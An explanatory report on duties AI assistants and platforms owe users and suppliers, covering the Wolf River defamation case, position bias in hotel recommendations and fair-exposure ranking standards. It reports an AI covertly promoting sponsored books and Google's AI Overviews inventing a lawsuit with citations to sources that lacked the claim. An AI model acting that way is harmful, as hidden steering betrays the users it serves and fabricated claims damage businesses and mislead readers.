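Hidden advertising is the clearest breach of loyalty, though it may not leave the user worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. An AI that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books persuaded far more people to pick one than ordinary search placement did. The people it persuaded were not significantly less likely to choose their book over a dollar, but the publishers of the other books still lost readers.

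The assistant's company can owe those publishers a duty to be honest and not to discriminate, but it doesn't owe them loyalty, because it can't act for both sides. Honesty and non-discrimination often help the user too. A traveller gains nothing when an assistant picks a hotel because it is first in the list, and may pay more.

The interests of users and suppliers conflict over newcomers. A marketplace can give a new hotel a turn at the top of the page, and customers can still scroll past it. An assistant that sends a family to an untried hotel to be fair to hotels is using their holiday to help someone else, and ought to ask them first. An assistant loyal to its user therefore has less room for an outcome duty than an ordinary ranking does, except where suppliers are so nearly equal that the user loses nothing when the assistant varies its choice.

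### The lawsuit that Google's AI invented

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that former customers said they cancelled because they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The company found the falsehoods in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results.

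Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025. The company alleges in its complaint that Google cited several sources for the claims, none of which contained the information. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million.

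Section 230 and the EU's hosting exemption both concern information provided by other people. That hardly describes a sentence that Google's own model wrote and that appears in none of its sources. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues on this ground that Section 230 doesn't cover such statements, and adds that no court had explicitly extended it to them. The defence would fit better if an assistant accurately repeated a customer's false review.

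A German court took a similar view in June 2026, in a case brought by two publishers whom AI Overviews had wrongly linked to scams. The court found that the overviews contained statements "that do not appear in the search results at all" (Belanger, 2026, *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*). It ordered Google to stop repeating them. The order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

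Two US claims against Google have recently survived its attempts to have them dismissed, though this doesn't mean that Google is liable. In July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of the other claim proceed.

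Much of Wolf River's case has concerned which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 a judge there ruled that Google had missed the deadline for doing so and sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. The ruling did not address whether Google is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, describes the claim as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. Wolf River's customers said why they had left, so it does not have to infer its losses from a fall in sales, as the barbecue chain in the Tabelog case did.

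Even a complete victory for Wolf River would do little for a hotel that an assistant never mentions, because defamation law requires a false statement about the business. A recommendation of a different hotel is also mostly opinion, which American courts have protected in search rankings.

### Developer, service or user?

Google developed the model behind AI Overviews, ran the search and published the answer, so Wolf River doesn't have to work out which company in a chain was at fault. Other suppliers will have to. Suppose a booking site builds an assistant on another company's model. The model favours the first hotel it reads about by 26 points, and the site lists hotels by commission, highest first. The hotels that pay most then get most of the recommendations. The developer didn't know how the site would order the hotels, and the site may not have known about the model's bias. Each can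 say that the other made the decision, as with the German credit bureau and the banks that used its scores.

The case for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer can retrain the model, and a flaw in the model affects every service built on it. Developers can also test for position effects before they release a model. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how each model responds to position, price and labels, which would let services choose between models and warn suppliers about updates.

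But the booking site, not the developer, decides which hotels the model chooses from and who pays for a place. The site can remove much of the unfairness at little expense by shuffling the list for every request. With five hotels, each would then come first a fifth of the time. Individual travellers would still get a somewhat arbitrary answer, so shuffling helps the hotels more than it helps the site meet its duty of loyalty to its users. The site could also run the model several times with the hotels in different orders and take the most common answer, though this would cost more.

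A small site can test a model even if nobody, including the developer, fully understands how it works. Baig and colleagues found the 26-point bias by changing the order of hotels and counting the answers. The site chose the model, controls the list and earns the commission, so it should be the first to answer to hotels and travellers. It could then recover some of its losses from a developer that had hidden a known defect, or from whoever supplied incorrect data, such as an outdated price.

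Google has put more of the burden on users. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary people would not take AI Overviews for fact because of the disclaimers. The law firm Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) notes that early defamation claims over AI have often failed where a company had used disclaimers or where the claimant couldn't prove harm. But a disclaimer mainly warns the person who reads the answer, while the harm falls on a business that may never see it. If Wolf River's account is right, customers also believed what they read.

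Users are responsible for what they ask. A guest who tells an assistant to avoid Black hosts does wrong, and so does a service that carries out the request. Users are also partly responsible for the choice of supplier if the assistant shows them several with prices and lets them decide. They are much less responsible if it shows them only one, because they can't compare it with suppliers they haven't seen, and telling the model to ignore the order of the list barely helps.

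## Could a platform carry out a duty to distribute business fairly?

A platform can have a duty to distribute business fairly only if it is able to do so. It can vary the order of its list, and a company whose AI assistant recommends one hotel at a time can have it recommend different hotels to different travellers. Platforms control exposure but not customers' choices, so a duty about outcomes would have to be mainly a duty about exposure. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of a fair share of exposure.

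### Four definitions of a fair share

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat a ranking as a lottery. The platform sets each supplier's odds of appearing in each place and draws an order for each customer. A supplier's exposure is the average attention it gets:

Eᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + pᵢ₃v₃ + …

Here pᵢ₁ is the chance that supplier i comes first, v₁ is the attention that first place gets, and so on down the list. A platform could then aim for any of these standards:

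- Proportion to merit: Eᵢ ÷ rᵢ is the same for every supplier, where rᵢ is the supplier's relevance.
- Proportion over time: Aᵢ ÷ Rᵢ is the same for every supplier, where Aᵢ is the attention it has received over a series of searches and Rᵢ is its total relevance in them.
- A guaranteed minimum: Eᵢ is at least α × m × k ÷ n, rounded down, where m customers each see k recommendations, n suppliers share them, and the platform chooses α between 0 and 1.
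- Parity between groups: the average Eᵢ is the same in each group, such as men and women, or new and established restaurants.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) proposed the standard of proportion over time because two equally good suppliers can't both come first in the same list. The minimum and parity standards ignore merit.

### What the standards do to two sellers

Sellers A and B had relevance scores of 0.81 and 0.80. When A always came first, it got 61% of the exposure and B got 39%. Dividing exposure in proportion to merit would give A 0.81 ÷ 1.61, or 50.3%. First place has an exposure of 1 and second place has 0.63, so A needs an average exposure of 50.3% of 1.63, which is 0.82. If A comes first with probability p, then p + 0.63 × (1 − p) = 0.82, so A would need to come first about 51% of the time.

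A ranking's value to customers is the sum of each seller's relevance multiplied by its exposure. With A always first, the total is 0.81 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.63, or about 1.314. The lottery lowers this total by 0.0018, or 0.14%, a loss of about one sale in 730.

Now suppose B's relevance is only 0.10. The table compares the standards in both cases, using 45% of exposure as an example of a guaranteed minimum.

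| Standard | A first (B at 0.80) | Cost to customers | A first (B at 0.10) | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match always first | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Proportion to merit | 51% | 0.14% | 100% | 0 |
| At least 45% each | 72% | 0.08% | 72% | 8.4% |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.14% | 50% | 15% |

Customers lose about the same amount under each standard when the sellers are nearly equal, but the standards conflict when one seller is much better. Proportion to merit would then entitle A to 89% of the exposure. The platform can give A no more than 61%, so it puts A first every time and customers lose nothing. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) avoids such impossible demands by requiring only that better suppliers don't get more than their proportional share. With these two places, customers never lose more than about 1.3% under proportion to merit, whatever B's relevance.

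Parity between groups can lower the quality of a ranking much more. Singh and Joachims give an example of six job applicants, three men followed by three women, each 0.01 less relevant than the one before. Ranking them by relevance gives the men about 1.8 times the women's exposure. Equalising the groups' average exposure lowers the ranking's quality by only 0.4%. But if the men's relevance were about 0.8 and the women's 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would lower it by about 21%, because roughly every second applicant in the ranking would be unsuitable.

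Making exposure proportional to merit looks like the best compromise, but the formula is somewhat arbitrary. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, ask why exposure should be proportional to merit and not to merit squared. A hotel twice as relevant as its only competitor would get 67% of the exposure under the first rule and 80% under the second, and the idea of merit gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice barely matters for A and B, since squaring gives A 50.6% instead of 50.3%.

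### Keeping accounts over thousands of searches

A lottery is fair only on average, so a supplier might be unlucky for weeks. Under Biega and colleagues' method, the platform instead records how much attention each supplier has received and how much it deserved based on its relevance, then chooses the next ranking to bring those totals as close together as possible.

Suppose the platform ranks A first in one search, and A gets 61% of the attention although it deserved 50.3%. The platform then ranks B first in the second search. Over the two searches, A has had slightly less attention than it deserved, so the platform ranks it first in the third. These small shortfalls add up, and eventually A gets an extra turn in first place.

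The method also lets the platform set a minimum quality for the ranking. Putting B first keeps 99.7% of the best order's quality when B's relevance is 0.80, but only 70% when it is 0.10. With a minimum of 90%, the platform could therefore put B first in the first case, where the two are nearly equal, but not in the second. This answers much of the objection that fairness to suppliers harms customers.

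Biega and colleagues tested the method in simulations with Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one version, every search was the same and only the top listing got any attention. Unfairness kept growing when the order was fixed, but with reordering and no quality floor, it returned almost to zero each time the number of searches reached a multiple of the number of listings. Hong Kong had 4,529 listings, so a site with ten such searches a day would need about 15 months to complete one round, which makes fairness over time much harder to achieve on a small platform than on a large one.

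Newcomers start with a balance of zero, which places them between suppliers who have had too much attention and those who have had too little. This would help seller C, the newcomer who was the best match but could never overtake A. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) argues that giving comparable exposure to suppliers of comparable relevance prevents the runaway popularity that can occur under a rule that merely puts better suppliers first.

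### A minimum for every business

Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, tested a guaranteed minimum with Google data on 11,172 customers and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. They simulated giving each customer 20 recommendations. When a standard prediction model chose the businesses each customer would like best, the less-exposed half of the businesses got only 5% of total exposure. When a simpler formula, rating divided by distance, was used instead, the less-exposed half got 32%.

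There were 223,440 recommendations to share, enough for 261 per business, so the algorithm starts with 261 copies of each. Customers take turns receiving the available business they are likely to prefer, and nobody receives the same one twice. If the copies run out or no suitable ones remain, the algorithm fills the rest of the lists with each customer's remaining favourites. Biswas and colleagues prove a guarantee that, with these numbers, ensures at least 97.7% of businesses reach the minimum and every business gets some exposure.

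In the simulations, customers' lists were almost as good as before. Random lists, and lists of the least-exposed businesses, were much worse. Popular businesses accounted for most of the lost exposure. The average loss across all businesses was at most about 20%.

Biswas and colleagues compare their guarantee to a minimum wage, which raises the lowest incomes without making incomes equal. But they assume that customers pay equal attention to all 20 places. If attention falls off as it did for A and B, twentieth place gets only about 23% as much attention as first place. A platform could then technically meet the guarantee by putting a restaurant at the bottom of 261 lists.

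Companies sometimes promise suppliers a minimum amount of business when it suits them. Biswas and colleagues mention that Airbnb used such a guarantee to attract hosts. Still, the evidence on what platforms lose by ranking fairly comes mostly from simulations, which use predicted customer behavior and can't show whether real customers would get annoyed and leave. In *Fair ranking*, a review of the research, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet proved in the real world that continually rebalancing exposure overcomes the advantage of early popularity.

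### Equal exposure, unequal sales

Exposure helps a supplier only if it brings customers. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) found that fair ranking in online hiring generally led employers to select more under-represented candidates, but that the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

Patro and colleagues show how an employer's prejudice can make the outcome of a fair ranking unfair. Suppose first, second and third place get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of an employer's attention. One employer sees a red-group worker followed by two blue-group workers, and another sees a blue-group worker followed by two red-group workers. Across the two rankings, each group gets a total exposure of 1. But if the second employer skips the blue-group worker and treats the other two as first and second, the red group gets 1.5 and the blue group 0.4. To make up for this, the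 platform would have to give the blue group extra exposure, which the first employer might see as favouritism.

Timing also matters. If two restaurants each spend 50 hours a month at the top of a delivery app, the one shown at dinner time will probably get more orders than the one shown in mid-afternoon. Customers also don't always stay with the products they are first shown. In another of Patro and colleagues' examples, five products each get 20% of the recommendations, but a fifth of the people who open a product's page move on to similar products shown there. Products that appear on many of these pages end up with 24% of the exposure, while one that appears on none gets 16%.

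A rule about exposure can even leave a weaker supplier worse off than chance would. In Saito and Joachims's example, a site shows one of two hotels to each of two guests. The first hotel has a 0.8 chance of suiting the first guest and a 0.5 chance of suiting the second. The second hotel's chances are 0.3 and 0.4. Total relevance is therefore 1.3 for the first hotel and 0.7 for the second, so the proportional rule gives them an average of 1.3 and 0.7 of the two views. The best way to follow the rule for the guests is to show the second hotel only to the second guest, 70% of the time. The second hotel can then expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 successful matches, compared with 0.35 if the site tossed a coin for each guest.

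Saito and Joachims propose two other tests. No supplier should do better with another supplier's places in the ranking than with its own, and none should do worse than under a random order. They find such a ranking by maximising the product of the suppliers' results. In the example, that means showing each guest a different hotel, which gives the hotels 0.8 and 0.4 matches and passes both tests. The guests' total falls from the maximum of 1.3 to 1.2. This is better than dividing exposure alone, because a hotel gains nothing from a view by someone who would never book.

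Suppliers with equal sales can still earn different amounts. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (Caldentey and Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a marketplace that gives every seller the same average share of orders but controls when the orders arrive. If 100 customers a day want a kettle and two sellers split them evenly, each seller needs about 50 kettles a day. If the marketplace instead sends all 100 customers to one seller chosen at random each day, each seller still averages 50 sales a day but must keep many more kettles in stock.

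A marketplace that charges for storage can profit from this, although going too far may drive sellers away from its warehouses. Caldentey and Xie find that splitting orders evenly makes each seller's sales most predictable. A standard based only on average sales would miss differences in predictability.

### Who measures merit?

Proportional standards require a score for each supplier's merit, and the platform usually calculates it from the same clicks, ratings and sales that suppliers are complaining about. In an example from Patro and colleagues, a biased model scores four equally good workers between 0.89 and 0.92, and sorting by score turns that small error into a large gap in exposure.

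Allocating exposure in proportion to merit greatly reduces the effect of such small errors. Even with its bonus for past sales, A would get only 51% of the exposure. Large errors remain a problem. If two restaurants are equally good but have scores of 0.8 and 0.6 because of customers' prejudice, the first gets 57% of the exposure and the second 43%. A platform may be able to remove some of the prejudice earlier, as one did by replacing stars with thumbs. When a platform suspects bias that it can't confidently correct, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention. That protects the restaurant with the unfair score, but it also helps bad restaurants whose low scores are accurate.

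Better data would reduce this conflict, and a fairness rule gives the platform a reason to collect it. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a platform free to maximise its own results can choose the candidate it knows most about. A platform that must be fair to less familiar candidates loses more from poor estimates, so it gains more from finding out how good those candidates are.

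### Copies, clicks and other tricks

Suppliers will respond to any rule that gives them exposure. Suppose two sellers each list two equally relevant products, and the platform recommends each product 25% of the time. If one seller adds a copy of a product, that seller's three listings get 60% of the recommendations and the other seller's two get 40%. *Incentives for Item Duplication Under Fair Ranking Policies* (Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues, 2021) found that fair-ranking rules can reward copying more than rules based only on relevance. Copying also gives customers more duplicates to look through.

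The platform could instead divide exposure by owner, but then a company with 21 restaurants might get no more than a single café. Biega and colleagues say that adding up the relevance of an organisation's listings would give larger organisations more exposure, and they leave policymakers to decide whether that is fair. Owners could also register several companies to get more exposure. Patro and colleagues suggest including features that are hard to copy, such as the number of reviews, in the relevance score. This would catch many copies, but it would also count against honest newcomers, who have few reviews.

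A proportional rule reduces the reward for fake clicks and reviews. If B fakes enough clicks to raise its relevance from 0.80 to 0.82, it overtakes A. Under a strict ranking, B's exposure jumps from 39% to 61%, but under a proportional rule it rises only from 49.7% to 50.3%. But the proportional rule reduces the reward for an honest improvement of the same size just as much. A platform that wants sellers to keep improving may therefore prefer a compromise, such as putting the better seller first 70% of the time.

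### Who should choose the standard?

A platform knows its own data best and can test how a rule affects customers. But its interests may conflict with those of both customers and suppliers. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (Chen, Huang and Lian, 2025) presents a model in which a platform can influence two sellers' prices by threatening to rank them second. Customers do best when the platform holds both sellers to the lowest price it can enforce and shows them in random order. But that arrangement gives the sellers their lowest combined profit, so a platform that takes a percentage of their income prefers high prices.

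When customers can search easily, the platform's best choice in this model is also a random order, but with the highest prices it can enforce. Equal turns therefore do not guarantee customers a good deal. Chen and colleagues suggest basing the platform's revenue on the number of sales instead of profits, which would bring its interests closer to customers' interests.

A regulator has less of a stake in the result, but would struggle to write one formula for every kind of platform. Singh and Joachims expect no single definition of fairness to suit every ranking, since job applicants have a stronger claim to fair treatment than library books do. Patro and colleagues doubt that theories about distributing essential goods apply to a single sale on a shopping site, since one sale is unlikely to change anyone's life. But a seller who gets most of their income from that site has a stronger claim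 than one sale would suggest.

Suppliers could say which complaints matter most and point out ways to cheat, but if given a vote, established suppliers might use it to keep newcomers out. The company could then choose a standard within limits that a regulator sets. It could also state how much quality it will give up to meet that standard, such as up to 2%, so that suppliers and customers can debate a specific figure.

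### What an auditor would need to see

An outsider can check some promises without the company's help. If a marketplace says that A comes first 51.4% of the time, an auditor who runs 1,000 independent searches should see A first about 514 times, and between 483 and 545 times in about 95% of such tests. But Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random draw to each user's identity, so that a user who repeats a search sees the same order. An auditor with one account would then see A first either every time or never, and so would need many accounts to check the odds.

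Outsiders can't see the relevance scores or the sales, so they can't tell whether 51.4% is the right figure. Drawing partly on Patro and colleagues' account of the data that researchers lack, an auditor would need:

- a dated record of which suppliers appeared in each place, including advertisements and recommendations elsewhere on the page;
- the relevance scores, the data behind them and an estimate of how uncertain they are;
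- clicks and sales, and whether customers changed the sort order or arrived from another site;
- changes to the page's design, and evidence of how much attention each place gets;
- which listings belong to the same owner.

A platform can estimate how much attention each position gets by swapping two results for some customers and comparing the clicks, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* notes. The auditor should be able to choose which results to swap, because a company that runs only its own tests could pick searches where position hardly matters.

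Checking parity between groups is harder, because platforms often don't know suppliers' race or sex. Patro and colleagues point out that privacy law may restrict collecting this data, and that guessing it leads to errors. Suppose a platform guesses which of two equally large groups each supplier belongs to and misclassifies 20% of each. If one group really gets 60% of the exposure and the other 40%, the platform's records will show 56% and 44%. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct the totals, but if the platform gave extra exposure to the disadvantaged group, some of it would still go to the wrong suppliers.
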